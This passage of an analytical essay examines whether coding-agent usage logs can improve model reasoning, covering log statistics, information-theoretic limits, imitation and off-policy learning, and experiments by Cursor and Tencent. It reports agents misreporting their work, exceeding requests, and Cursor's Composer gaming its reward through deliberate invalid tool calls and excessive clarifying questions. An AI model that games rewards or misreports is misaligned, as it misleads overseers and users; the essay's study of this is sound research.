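| User | 13 prompts of 100 tokens | 1,300 | 1.5% | 1.3 billion |
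| Model | 111 tool calls of 150 tokens and 13 replies of 300 | 20,550 | 23.2% | 20.6 billion |
| Environment | 111 results of 600 tokens | 66,600 | 75.3% | 66.6 billion |
| Total | | 88,450 | 100% | 88.5 billion |

The users' share of the text is not very sensitive to these assumptions. It would be 7% if prompts were five times as long, and 2.4% if tool results were half as long. Including reasoning traces, which the estimate omits, would raise the model's share. The estimate also treats every prompt as written by a human, although *RealSWE* found that models or tools had written about half of the opening requests in its snapshot.

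A large traffic figure can include little new text, because each call to the model repeats the earlier text of the session. The same session needs about 124 calls, one for each tool call and one for each final reply. If the text builds up evenly, the average call includes half of the 88,450 tokens, so the model processes about 5.5 million tokens in all, 62 times as many as the log contains. Some agents shorten their history during long sessions, which would reduce the ratio.

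If all of Google's API traffic consisted of sessions like this one, there would be about 250 million sessions a month. That assumption is certainly false, but it gives a generous upper estimate. The logs would contain 22 trillion tokens a month, or 7% of Epoch AI's central estimate of the stock of human text. Users would have written about 0.3 trillion of those tokens, or 0.1% of the stock. The logs would match the stock in a little over a year, but only if the count included the models' own output and the contents of files that mostly existed already.

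Even at that scale, people would have written only a small part of the logs. That part may still be more valuable than the rest, because a developer could not have produced it without users.

Session lengths also vary widely, and a few very long sessions raise the averages. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* reports a median of five user messages per Claude Code session and three per session inside a code editor. A million typical sessions would therefore contain much less than the table suggests.

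### How the agents fail

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* examines the objections more closely. It covers 20,574 sessions, of which 14,789 come from SpecStory, a tool that exports chat histories from code editors and terminals. The other 5,785 come from an early version of *SWE-chat*, so the two studies share some data. A language model read each full session and listed, with quotations, the episodes in which the user had to correct the agent. A second pass removed claims that the conversation did not support.

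That second pass rejected almost half of the 29,896 episodes in the first list. In some, the model had flagged behaviour as wrong although the user had not complained, and in others it had guessed at facts missing from the log. Two experts checked 200 of the 16,118 remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. The logs can therefore yield fairly reliable examples of failure, but a developer who skipped the second pass would train a model to avoid many things that no user had minded.

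The episodes fall into seven classes. The shares add up to more than 100% because one episode can belong to several.

| Class of failure | Share of episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking an explicit instruction | 38.3% | The user wants one small database change and gets a full migration procedure |
| Misreading what the user wants | 27.0% | The user asks for numbered pages and gets endless scrolling |
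| Misreporting its own work | 22.6% | The agent announces a successful upload that never happened |
| Writing faulty code | 17.8% | An edit stops the program from compiling |
| Misdiagnosing the project | 11.6% | The agent blames stored temporary files for an error in one source file |
| Going beyond the request | 10.2% | The user asks for an explanation and the agent changes the code |
| Running a command incorrectly | 2.9% | The agent tests the wrong part of the project |

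Only two of these classes, faulty code and misdiagnosis, look much like poor reasoning about a technical problem. The three most common involve following instructions, understanding the user and reporting honestly. These failures could share a cause with poor reasoning, such as not checking work, but a model could improve greatly in all three areas without getting better at solving unfamiliar problems.

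Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of failures per user message fell, and a growing share of those that remained were violated instructions and false reports rather than faulty code and misdiagnosis. The study suggests that training may reward code that passes tests more than it rewards obedience and honesty, which are harder to check automatically. If so, usage logs are most useful for correcting faults that tests miss, and most of those faults are not what people mean by the reasoning gap.

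In 91% of the episodes, the conversation also did not show whether anyone had fixed the problem, since users report failures more often than they confirm successes. Among the episodes that did show this, the agent noticed and corrected its own mistake in only 3%. Logs often show that something went wrong without showing which step was responsible or what would have been right. The study could not determine the cause of 27% of all failures, or of about half of those involving faulty code.

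### Sessions that never reach the public collections

People who install a tool to record their work and then publish the recordings are unlikely to be typical users. Baumann and colleagues describe them as early adopters. The September data come from only 589 users, who contributed about 30 sessions each on average, and about 16% of the sessions come from the project that develops Entire. The most common type of user is the "expert nitpicker", the researchers' term for someone who knows the subject well and corrects details while keeping to the same goal. Such people probably give better feedback than the average user, so sessions from a company's millions of ordinary customers would likely be of lower quality.

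The collection also misses many failures. If a programmer abandons the agent's work and saves nothing, Entire does not add the session to the public record. A language model gave the recorded sessions an average success score of 73 out of 100. Baumann and colleagues calculate that if abandoned sessions made up 20% of all sessions and each scored zero, the average would be about 59. The abandoned sessions may be the most valuable for training, because they contain tasks that the agent could not do. An AI company would have them on its own servers, but the log might simply stop, and then nobody could tell whether the agent had failed or the user had left for another reason.

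Developers can do more with a session if they can rebuild the project as it was, let a new model attempt the same task and check the result automatically. In *SWE-Together*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried this with 11,260 sessions from four public sources, including *SWE-chat*, and ended with 109 tasks, fewer than one for every hundred sessions.

Much of the loss came from their filters. They kept only sessions with several real user messages, substantial code changes by the agent and an identifiable public project. They then removed work whose result depended on something outside the project, such as a live service, private passwords or a discussion with other programmers. Finally, an agent had to restore the right version of the project in an isolated environment and write tests for it.

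A company collecting training tasks could accept many more than Wu and colleagues, who wanted a small and very reliable test, and it would also have access to private projects. But even if it turned sessions into tasks at ten times their rate, a million sessions would yield fewer than 100,000 tasks, and work that depends on live systems and other people would still be the hardest to include.

Tests written for one solution can also reject another that works equally well. Wu and colleagues therefore had a language model judge each result against a fixed list of goals, using the tests as evidence. A log records one user's path through a task, and turning that record into a fair check of a different path takes a good deal of extra work.

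### Who may train on the logs

To train on a session, an AI company needs both a copy of it and permission to use it. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* compared the rules for the main coding agents in January 2026. Individual users of Claude Code could choose whether to let Anthropic use their sessions to improve its models. Anthropic kept the sessions for five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they refused. Subscribers to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had a similar choice, and OpenAI also kept their sessions for 30 days if they refused.

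Google's rules for its agent, Gemini CLI, were more complicated and depended on the type of account. Google told individual users not to submit anything they would not want a reviewer to see or the company to use to improve its products. It anonymized free users' sessions, so it could no longer find a particular person's data to delete. The essay advised anyone worried about this to use Gemini only through a paid account.

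None of the three gave ordinary users a way to view or delete a single stored session. To get one deleted, a user had to close the account, or opt out of training and wait for the 30 days to pass. This is a bigger problem with agents than with chatbots, because an agent reads files on its own. The essay gives the example of someone who asks for a note-taking program and forgets that one of the notes contains a medical record. The agent may read that note while looking through the files, and the record then ends up in the log.

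Companies revise these rules often. Oderinwale notes in *Automation's appetite for human traces* that Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025 and began to train on consumer conversations unless users opted out. An opt-out rule presumably brings in far more sessions than an opt-in rule, since many users never change a setting.

Storing logs for five years matters most for uses that need a large archive, such as pre-training, and less for a method like Cursor's, which trains a model on users' reactions within hours.

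Business accounts usually have separate contracts, which often include the promise Forethought mentions not to train on customers' data. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests that more people may use agents through such contracts as the tools spread at work. If they do, the number of sessions could grow quickly while the number available for training grows slowly or falls. Forecasts of better reasoning based on adoption figures would then include many sessions that no developer can train on.

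The maker of the program people work in may also get the data before the maker of the model. Oderinwale points to Cursor, which began with a code editor that ran other companies' models and then used its customers' feedback to build its own. She expects companies to compete for data in the same way in other professions, and thinks this favours whoever already has the most users.

Coding agents normally leave a full copy of each session on the user's computer. *The Coding Agent Data Deal* suggests that groups of users could pool these copies and sell them to AI companies. They would first have to remove private information, which is difficult in files this long. The essay also points out that removing names does not remove a person's way of making decisions or solving problems. A model could still learn to imitate that, which is the main objection for some users.

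Developers can avoid some of these problems by paying people to record their computer work, since the person agrees in advance and the developer chooses the task. OpenAI reportedly bought demonstrations of this kind from former investment bankers, though these may not have been full screen recordings. Recordings cost more than agent logs because the company has to pay for every hour, whereas users produce logs in the course of their own work.

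Oderinwale identifies two difficulties that payment does not remove. The recording has to be detailed enough to keep the context without becoming a list of keystrokes. It also has to show the reason for each action, and experts often can't explain their own judgement accurately even when asked. She describes one research system that monitors everything a person does on a computer and uses it to generate statements about what they know and are working on. These statements might supply some of the missing reasons, but they would be a model's guesses.

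### Work that leaves few usable logs

Public logs cover open-source programming best. Most of the projects in *SWE-chat* are applications or tools for other programmers, and most of the prompts are in English. Public logs contain little from companies' private software. Baumann and colleagues suspect that agents may do worse on old, undocumented code and perhaps better on well-organised internal code.

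Model developers can't easily get logs of much of the work done outside programming. Oderinwale lists companies that sell AI tools to lawyers, doctors and investment bankers. These companies' logs may contain many expert corrections, but their customers are bound by confidentiality and won't adopt a tool that they can't trust with their clients' secrets. Some AI companies have started to send engineers to work inside large customers. Goldman Sachs, for example, brought in Anthropic's engineers to build agents for tasks that normally go to first-year analysts. This access does not by itself give the developer a right to train on the data its engineers see.

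Even unrestricted access to logs would not help much with work whose results appear long after the session ends. A programmer can often tell within minutes whether a program runs, but a scientist may need years to find out whether a research question was worth asking, and people may never agree about whether a politician made the right decision. Agents can help with such work and produce long logs, but users often don't yet know whether an answer is good when they accept it.

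## What a model can learn from logs in theory

The model writes about a quarter of the text in a log, by the rough estimate for the *SWE-chat* sessions. If a developer trains the same model on this text without selecting among the sessions, the model should on average learn nothing from it. In the three-line proof, p(x) is the model's probability of producing output x, Σ sums over all possible outputs, and the gradient ∇ is the rate at which a quantity changes as each weight changes.

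1. The probabilities of all possible outputs add up to one: Σ p(x) = 1.
2. The total is one whatever the weights are, so its gradient is zero: Σ ∇p(x) = 0.
3. Since ∇p(x) = p(x) ∇log p(x), it follows that Σ p(x) ∇log p(x) = 0.

The last sum is the average push that fine-tuning gives the weights when the examples are the model's own samples. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a teaching text on reinforcement learning, proves in the same way that this average is zero. Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 and "no" with probability 0.3, and one weight controls the balance. Each sampled "yes" pushes the weight up by 0.3, and each "no" pushes it down by 0.7. The upward pushes are smaller but more frequent, so they cancel the downward ones on average: 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.

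The proof assumes that the samples come from the current weights, that the sampling follows the model's own probabilities exactly, and that the developer keeps every sample. The result also holds only on average, so a small batch still moves the weights at random. Over many rounds, these errors can contribute to model collapse, in which rarer kinds of output disappear.

Models improved in an experiment at Apple even though their training violated the assumption about sampling. In *Embarrassingly Simple Self-Distillation Improves Code Generation*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned each model on its own answers to about 10,000 programming problems. They used one answer per problem and did not check whether the answers worked. One model's success rate on a separate programming test rose from 42.4% to 55.3%, and five other models gained between 2.1 and 7.5 percentage points.

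The researchers had changed the sampling temperature, which controls how often a model picks unlikely tokens, and had excluded the least likely tokens. They argue that this helps because some places in code allow only one correct token, while others allow several approaches. Training on the altered samples made stray tokens less likely where precision mattered and kept the variety elsewhere. The original model scored between 41.3% and 43.5% when its temperature was changed without training. The cut-off seems to have supplied information that the samples lacked, namely that very unlikely tokens are usually mistakes. A developer can apply the cut-off to any set of problems, so this kind of improvement does not need users.

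Random rewards should teach nothing either, because they favour good and bad attempts equally. Yet some researchers reported large gains on a mathematics test after training Qwen-Math models with rewards decided by a coin toss. Some suspected that these models had already seen the test problems, and others blamed quirks of the training method and the evaluation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found gains in other model families, so contamination of Qwen-Math can't fully explain the results. Anyone who trains on users' reactions should therefore repeat the training with the reactions shuffled among the sessions. If the model improves just as much, the improvement did not come from what the users thought.

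Apart from such effects, a model can learn from its own logs only through the user's messages, the environment's responses and the outcome of the session, because the model supplied everything else.

### How much an outcome can teach

The simplest way to use an outcome is to keep the sessions that succeeded and discard the rest. If a session succeeds with probability p, learning whether it did conveys on average

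H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely, so an outcome carries 1 bit at p = 0.5. At p = 0.01 it carries about 0.081 bits, and a million sessions carry at most about 81,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes. The same holds at p = 0.99, so sessions on tasks that the agent nearly always completes are as uninformative as those on tasks it nearly always fails.

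Most of those 81,000 bits come from the 10,000 successes. Each success, at odds of one in a hundred, carries 6.6 bits, while each failure carries about 0.014. In *sft v rl* (2025), a collection of researchers' comments on the subject, Rishabh Agarwal suggests that a success at odds of one in a million should change the weights more than one at odds of one in ten. By the same formula, the two successes carry about 20 and 3.3 bits. To use this information, the developer has to recognise the rare success.

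Labels lose information quickly as errors increase. In *SWE-chat*, the labels for users' objections matched those of experts in 79 of 100 cases. If we assume that the experts are correct, and that objections and other turns are equally common and equally often mislabelled, each label carries about 0.26 bits, a quarter of what a perfect label would.

Patel compares outcomes with direct answers in *bits per sample*. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and has to complete "The sky is". If it starts by guessing at random, learning that the next word is "blue" gives it 16.6 bits, while learning only whether its guess was right gives it an average of 0.00018 bits. The two are equally informative once the model is right half the time. Patel adds that each tenfold improvement in the success rate tends to take about the same amount of computing power. Going from a success rate of one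 in 100,000 to near certainty takes five such improvements, and an outcome provides less than half a bit during the first four.

### Ord's argument about inefficient training

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that reinforcement learning gives a model between a thousand and a million times less information per hour of training than pre-training does.

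He starts with next-token prediction. A token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 can provide at most about 16 bits of information. A partly trained model can already predict much of what comes next, so he estimates that each token provides about 3 bits for most of training. As a check, he divides his estimate of GPT-4's storage, about 30 trillion bits, by its roughly 10 trillion training tokens, and again gets 3 bits per token.

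Reinforcement learning that only marks each attempt as a pass or fail gives at most one bit of information per attempt. Ord estimates that reasoning models of o1's generation wrote more than 10,000 tokens per attempt, which gives less than one bit per 10,000 tokens. He guesses that agent tasks that take a person an hour or two use a million tokens, which gives less than one bit per million. The average *SWE-chat* session would fall between these, with at most one bit for about 20,000 tokens of model output. A developer who uses logs doesn't have to pay for that output again, but the signal is just as sparse.

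Ord points out that these are upper limits, so a model may learn less. Graded rewards could raise the limits, and some bits are more useful than others. Knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a website rarely is.

Ord also has to explain why reinforcement learning has worked so well on mathematics and programming. He guesses that the missing information limits a model's breadth. Pre-training covers thousands of subjects that nobody chose, from fashion advice to the Ming dynasty, so a model that improved on one test used to improve on many others. Reinforcement learning can make a model very good at the tasks a developer selects without improving it much at others. In DeepMind's early work on Atari games, training on one game usually made it harder to learn another. If Ord is right, outcome labels from logs would make an agent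 better at what its users already ask for but help little with the unfamiliar problems where the reasoning gap appears.

### Whether a few bits are enough

A small amount of information can still change a model a great deal if the model already has the useful skills and training only has to select them. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* describes a mathematics run in which a model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. At one bit per attempt, the outcomes carried at most 320,000 bits. The lab used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones. Training three million added weights worked as well as retraining all eight billion original ones. The lab also calculates that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known early reasoning model, learned from 5.3 million attempts. At one bit each, the outcomes of those attempts would fit in less than a megabyte.

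Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, raised a Qwen model's score on school mathematics problems from 76% to 91% by training only 13 numbers, which take up 26 bytes. Fine-tuning the same 13 numbers on written solutions raised the score to only 83%.

The paper attributes the difference to how easily training can separate useful features from incidental ones. A written solution contains both a method and a particular choice of words, and fine-tuning gives every token equal weight. When a model makes several attempts and receives a reward for each, useful features tend to occur in the attempts with higher rewards. Incidental features occur in attempts with high and low rewards alike, so their effects cancel.

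Twenty-six bytes can't hold the answers to thousands of problems, so the model must have learned something that applies to all of them. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses the same tiny updates to derive mathematical limits on how much worse a model can do on new problems than on its training problems. Such limits normally apply only to new problems of the same kind, so they don't guarantee transfer to different kinds.

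Morris and colleagues suspect that the model already had the knowledge it needed and mainly learned a different style, such as writing longer solutions. They tested only mathematics. Llama models needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, perhaps because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. Although the experiment is good evidence that a few bits can bring out a skill the model already has, it does little to show that they can create a new one.

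Beren Millidge once accepted reasoning like Ord's but found it hard to reconcile with how quickly reinforcement learning works, sometimes within ten training steps. In *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), he proposes that next-token prediction supplies many bits, but mostly about tokens that have little effect on whether an attempt succeeds. He thinks the weight updates from these tokens drown out the updates from the few that matter. As evidence, he notes that imitating a model's own successful attempts works less well than reinforcement learning on the same kind of attempts, even though imitation gives a signal at every token and would win easily if bits per token were decisive.

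Millidge calls his account speculative, and he agrees with much of Ord's conclusion. He thinks reinforcement learning can move a model only a short distance from its pre-trained state, though in a very precise direction. In his view, it could not teach a model language from scratch and does not generalise far. Ord has also argued that the results of reinforcement learning improve slowly as developers spend more on it, but Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) describes the data on this as limited.

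Patel raises a problem that more outcomes might not solve. A model can pass a test by stepping back to work out a good general approach, or by matching the problem to a familiar trick, and both earn the same reward. The trick is simpler, so the model tries it more often, and training reinforces it until the model hardly ever uses the general approach. This would produce much the same behaviour as Ruthenis's templates, and an accepted edit in a log is no better than a passed test at showing which method the model used.

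GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method, has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt with the group's average. Logs rarely allow this comparison because a user normally makes a request only once. If a developer simply rewards the sessions that went well, much of the reward goes to easy requests. The developer can instead estimate each request's chance of success and subtract it from the reward. The zero-gradient result guarantees that the subtraction leaves the average update unchanged, but how much it reduces the noise in the updates depends on how good the estimate is.

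### What corrections and error messages add

In *sft v rl*, Susan Zhang objects that the limit of one bit per attempt comes from scoring only the end result. Reinforcement learning can use as many scores as a developer can supply. The average *SWE-chat* session has 111 tool calls, so a judge that marked each one as a success or a failure could provide up to 111 bits. A passing test may still mislead the judge, as line 7 of the membership-list session would.

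The text of a session contains far more information than its final outcome, which provides at most one bit. At Ord's figure of 3 bits per token, a 100-token correction contains about 300 bits, and all the user's prompts in an average session contain nearly 4,000. The tool results are longer but often repeat files that the model has already read. Even at a tenth of a bit per token, they would contain more than 6,000 bits per session.

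Patel makes a similar point about people. An entrepreneur who has started several companies has learned a lot, but very little of it from whether the last one succeeded. She watched what customers and employees did and revised her understanding of how businesses work. Patel doesn't know what the equivalent would be for a model.

Next-token prediction is one possible way to learn from logs. A model trained to predict tool results learns what its commands do. With enough examples like line 4, it could predict, before running the export, that a missing birth date will crash it. Learning to predict the user's next message would similarly teach it which edits people complain about. But a model may predict a complaint accurately and still make the edit that provokes it, so the developer needs a second step, such as extracting hints as Wang and colleagues do, to change the model's behaviour.

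Most of these extra bits are also of little use. They record file names, version numbers and one person's way of phrasing things. Tool results don't mark which details will matter in the next project, and Morris and colleagues' objection to written solutions applies here as well. Outcomes carry much less information, but nearly all of it is relevant. A method that uses the outcome to decide which parts of the text are worth learning could combine the relevance of outcomes with the larger amount of information in the rest of the log.

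### Imitating whole sessions

Reinforcement learning works only if the model sometimes succeeds. Millidge notes that ordinary web text has few examples of agents at work, so developers first train the model on data that resembles the target tasks, a stage called mid-training. Logs of successful sessions are an obvious source of such data. If imitating them raised the success rate from 1% to 50%, the outcome of each later attempt would provide about twelve times as much information on average.

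Imitation has its own weakness, which researchers studied in robots and games long before language models used tools. A learner that copies an expert almost perfectly will still make an occasional mistake. *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) explains that the mistake can take the learner into a situation the expert never reached. The learner has no example to follow there, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

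In 2010, Ross and Bagnell worked out how badly a learner's errors can compound. If the learner chooses a wrong action with probability ε in the situations that the expert reaches, and a task takes T steps, the extra loss can grow as εT², according to the summary in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021). With an error rate of 0.001 and 100 steps, that is 0.001 × 100² = 10 steps' worth of loss.

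The square appears because an early mistake ruins more steps than a late one. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the probability that the first mistake comes at step t as ε(1 − ε)^(t − 1). A learner that never recovers then loses the remaining T − t + 1 steps. For the same numbers, the average loss is 4.9 steps, about half of Ross and Bagnell's limit. Doubling the length of the task would nearly quadruple the average loss.

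Suppose someone watches the learner and shows it what to do after each of its own mistakes. If it can then recover at once, each mistake affects only one step, and the expected number of extra wrong steps is εT = 0.001 × 100 = 0.1. This is a hundredth of Ross and Bagnell's limit, with the same error rate per step.

This advantage depends on mistakes being reversible. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that without further assumptions, no method can prevent error from growing with the square of the task's length in the worst case, even if the learner may interact with its surroundings and consult the expert. An agent could face such a case if it deleted the only copy of the membership list, because no demonstration would show it how to continue.

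The calculation also depends on how the task is scored. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) states the limit as the maximum total reward, times the number of steps, times the error rate. If every step can earn a point, the maximum reward is T, the number of steps, so the limit again grows with the square of T. If a task can only pass or fail, the maximum reward is 1, and the limit in the example is 0.1, or at most ten extra failures in a hundred tasks. The larger limit suits an agent that keeps changing files after its first mistake, since someone has to undo each change.

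A model can learn more about recovering from mistakes from logs than from perfect demonstrations, because logs include error messages, failed attempts and complaints, often followed by a recovery. However, these recoveries correct the mistakes of the agent that produced the log, and a new model will make some different mistakes that they don't cover. A company that keeps releasing its current model and collecting reactions to it, as Cursor does, comes closer to correcting that model's own mistakes.

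### Sessions from an older model

Logs go out of date for reinforcement learning as soon as the weights change. The basic update averages over what the current model would do, weighted by reward. A session from last year's model records what a different model did, so it is off-policy. OpenAI warns in its teaching text that a batch of attempts is guaranteed to be connected to performance only for the first update. A developer who keeps training on the same batch can make the model much worse while the quantity being minimised keeps falling.

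The zero-gradient result doesn't hold for such sessions either. If q(x) is the old model's probability for an output, fine-tuning on everything it wrote pushes the weights by Σ q(x) ∇log p(x) on average. This sum is generally not zero, and it moves the current model towards the old one. Such training is useful if the sessions come from a better model or a skilled person. If they come from a weaker, older model, the developer has to select the good ones, or the current model will pick up the old model's faults.

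The usual fix is to reweight the old data. If the old model gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the current model gives it 0.3, the token gets a weight of 0.3 / 0.2 = 1.5. Weighting each whole session by its own probability ratio gives the right update on average, provided the old probabilities are accurate and the old model could have produced anything the current model might.

But an average may need an enormous number of sessions to become reliable, because a session's weight is the product of the weights of the tokens the model wrote. If the current model is 1% more likely than the logged model was to write each of 1,000 tokens, the session's weight is about 21,000, and if it is 1% less likely, the weight is about 0.00004. A few sessions then determine the update. Chen and colleagues describe the standard compromise, which weights each token separately and limits how much each weight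 can affect the update. This keeps updates stable but makes them slightly wrong on average.

Language models tolerate such errors poorly. Millidge observes that programs for Atari games learned well from large stores of old attempts, whereas tiny numerical differences between the software that generates text and the software that trains on it can make a language model's training collapse. He suspects that after so much pre-training, almost any push in a slightly wrong direction harms the model. Reweighting works well enough for small differences, and Morris and colleagues used it to correct a numerical mismatch of this kind in their own experiment, but a year-old archive differs much more from what the current model would generate.

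Reweighting also can't show the result of an action the old agent never tried, such as running the export before editing it. It requires the probabilities that the old model gave its text, which many logs don't store, and a human expert's actions come with no probabilities. Users also bring harder tasks to a better agent, so even a perfectly reweighted log reflects only the requests they made to the old one.

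An old request remains useful if a developer can rebuild the project, as Wu and colleagues did for a small share of sessions. The current model can then attempt the request again, which produces on-policy data, but the original user can't react to the new attempt.

### What each part of a log could improve

The current model has the most to learn from the parts of a log that it did not write. It is much less certain that those parts also make it a faster learner, because there is no theoretical reason to expect more examples alone to do that.

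| Part of the log | What it can teach | Which weakness in reasoning it could reduce |
|---|---|---|
| The current model's output, unfiltered | Nothing on average | None |
| An older model's output, unfiltered | The older model's habits, good and bad | None, unless the older model was better at something |
| Successful sessions by a stronger model or a person | Methods that the current model lacks | Errors on unfamiliar problems, mainly those close to the examples |
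| Passed tests and accepted edits | Which of its existing methods the model should use more often | Errors on unfamiliar problems, if training favours a general habit such as checking |
| Tool results and error messages | What actions lead to, and how to notice a mistake | Loss of direction in long tasks |
| The user's requests | Which tasks people bring and how they describe them | Errors on unfamiliar problems, by making those problems familiar |
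| The user's corrections | What the user meant, and how to recover from a particular mistake | Loss of direction in long tasks; the need for too much practice, if the model gets better at learning from corrections in general |

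## Experiments that trained models on usage logs

Several companies and research groups have trained models on records of real use, and most report that users, or a model standing in for them, preferred the results. None of these experiments shows that real users' logs help a model reason about unfamiliar problems. Most did not test this, and the two that found gains on general reasoning tests used simulated users or agents doing prepared tasks.

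### Cursor's live training

Cursor's training of Composer on users' reactions comes closest to the idea that an agent could improve just from being used. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments, but Jackson and colleagues point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person giving the instructions. Cursor's five-hour cycle of release, feedback and retraining avoids this problem because the users and their projects are real.

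Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users. The agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and users' waiting time fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting levels, the number of users or the margin of error. About 59% of agent-written lines survived in the *SWE-chat* sessions, so a relative increase of 2.28% would raise that to about 60%. The largest change was in speed, which users value but which is a poor measure of reasoning.

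Composer also found ways to earn reward without doing better work. Cursor at first discarded any example in which the model made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task, because the failure then didn't count against it. Cursor fixed this by treating invalid calls as bad examples.

The other case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so the model could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking a clarifying question instead. Sometimes a question is the right response. In the membership-list session, the agent should have asked what to do about members without a birth date before it left them out. But nothing in Cursor's reward discouraged the model from asking too often, and the share of responses with edits began to drop. Cursor noticed the drop in its monitoring and changed the reward.

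Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to catch, because people who need working software will complain. In their view, if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. But the reward may well not capture that. The *SWE-chat* users kept code with security weaknesses, and a model could learn to produce more of whatever its users fail to notice. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit, which is too soon for many faults to appear. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback on longer tasks to be rarer but clearer, since users will judge a finished piece of work.

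They are also exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations, which might answer part of Patel's objection about knowledge specific to one workplace. However, they say that the rewards are noisy and that training needs large batches. A big software company might produce enough sessions, but the biologist's laboratory with its own way of preparing slides almost certainly would not.

Most outsiders can't repeat the experiment because they don't have the users. Cursor had earlier used the same approach for Tab, its code completion model, which handled more than 400 million requests a day. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Tab's training with a language model in place of the users, scoring each completion from 0 to 10. After training on about 3,000 examples, a model with 1.5 billion weights improved its score on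 a separate set from 4.5 to 6.9, while a much larger model from the same family scored 6.5.

The same kind of judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, so some of the improvement may just reflect the judge's preferences. The experiment shows that the training software works, but it doesn't show what real users would have added. If the claim in the title of *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) is right, a judging model cannot fully replace real users.

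### What Composer 2 learned in simulation

Composer's large gains on coding tests should not be credited to live training. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company took an existing model, Kimi K2.5, and continued its pre-training mostly on code. It then used reinforcement learning in environments that imitate Cursor sessions, where the model could attempt each problem several times, which live use rarely allows.

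Cursor measured the percentage scores below with its own agent software. CursorBench contains tasks from the company's engineers, SWE-bench Multilingual contains bugs from public projects, and Terminal-Bench contains tasks to complete in a terminal.

| Model | CursorBench | SWE-bench Multilingual | Terminal-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.0 | 65.1 | 47.3 |
| Composer 1.5 | 44.2 | 65.9 | 47.9 |
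| Composer 2 | 61.3 | 73.7 | 61.7 |

Kimi's developer, testing with its own software, reports a score of 73.0 on SWE-bench Multilingual, which would put Composer 2 less than a point ahead of the model it started from. Composer 2 improved much more on the other two tests. Simulated training and additional code can therefore produce large gains in coding ability, while the evidence for live training consists of changes of a few per cent in how users react.

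Cursor also found that the reinforcement learning raised both the model's average score and its score on the best of several attempts. The training seems to have helped the model find new solutions to Cursor's coding tasks, because the best of several attempts would hardly have improved if the model had only become more consistent at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. However, this result also comes from simulated sessions.

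Simulation did not prevent reward hacking either. At one stage the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, and at another it used the terminal for everything. Cursor added rewards to discourage these habits.

Usage logs did help in another way. Cursor built a test, CursorBench, from its engineers' real sessions. The median request is 390 characters long, while the public tests that Cursor compared have medians between 1,185 and 3,055. The median solution changes 181 lines, compared with seven to ten in two widely used bug-fixing tests. Real programmers evidently ask for larger changes in shorter requests. A company can use that information to design better simulated tasks without training on the sessions.

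The simulated environment can also include the exact software that users run, even when no real users are involved. *Train What You Deploy* (2026) trains a model inside a production coding agent, but the tasks come from a prepared collection of terminal exercises.

### Learning from the code that users keep

Cursor's rewards are based on how users responded to the model's work. A developer can also train a model directly on the work that users ended up with. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) did this for code completion, in which a model suggests text to insert where the programmer is typing. They used data from programmers at Tencent Cloud, where more than 10,000 people a day used the company's coding assistant and each made an average of 273 completion requests.

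When the model makes a suggestion, their system records the code before and after the cursor. It then tracks the code between those two parts until the user moves to another file or changes the surrounding code. The system treats whatever is there at that point as the correct answer, whether the user accepted the suggestion, changed it or typed something else. Another language model shortens the answer to a single logical step, and a check removes faulty code, passwords and personal information.

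Dong and colleagues fine-tuned a model of about seven billion weights on 50,000 such examples and compared it with the same kind of model fine-tuned on ordinary human-written data. Over five months, the share of suggestions that users accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. The new model had learned more than the habits of Tencent's own programmers, since the acceptance rate among users outside the company was 37.6%, compared with 25.0% for the comparison model, with gains in every programming language listed.

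The five-month figure does not isolate the effect of the user data, because the team kept improving how it extracted, filtered and mixed the examples. Users often need no suggestion, so some examples taught the model to make none, and the team found that including too many of these examples made the model overly cautious.

Suggesting code at better times would also raise the acceptance rate, even if the code were no better. The acceptance rate rose by 39% in relative terms, but the share of all code that came from the model rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. If the model had made as many suggestions as before, of the same average length, that share would have risen to about 49%. The model therefore probably made fewer or shorter suggestions, and some of the gain in acceptance probably came from avoiding suggestions that users did not want.

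In a separate test on Python code, Dong and colleagues varied the number of training examples from 30,000 to 200,000. The model's completions became closer to the reference answers as the data grew. Some results were irregular, but the improvement showed no sign of levelling off. This supports the claim that more user data improves performance on the task that produced it.

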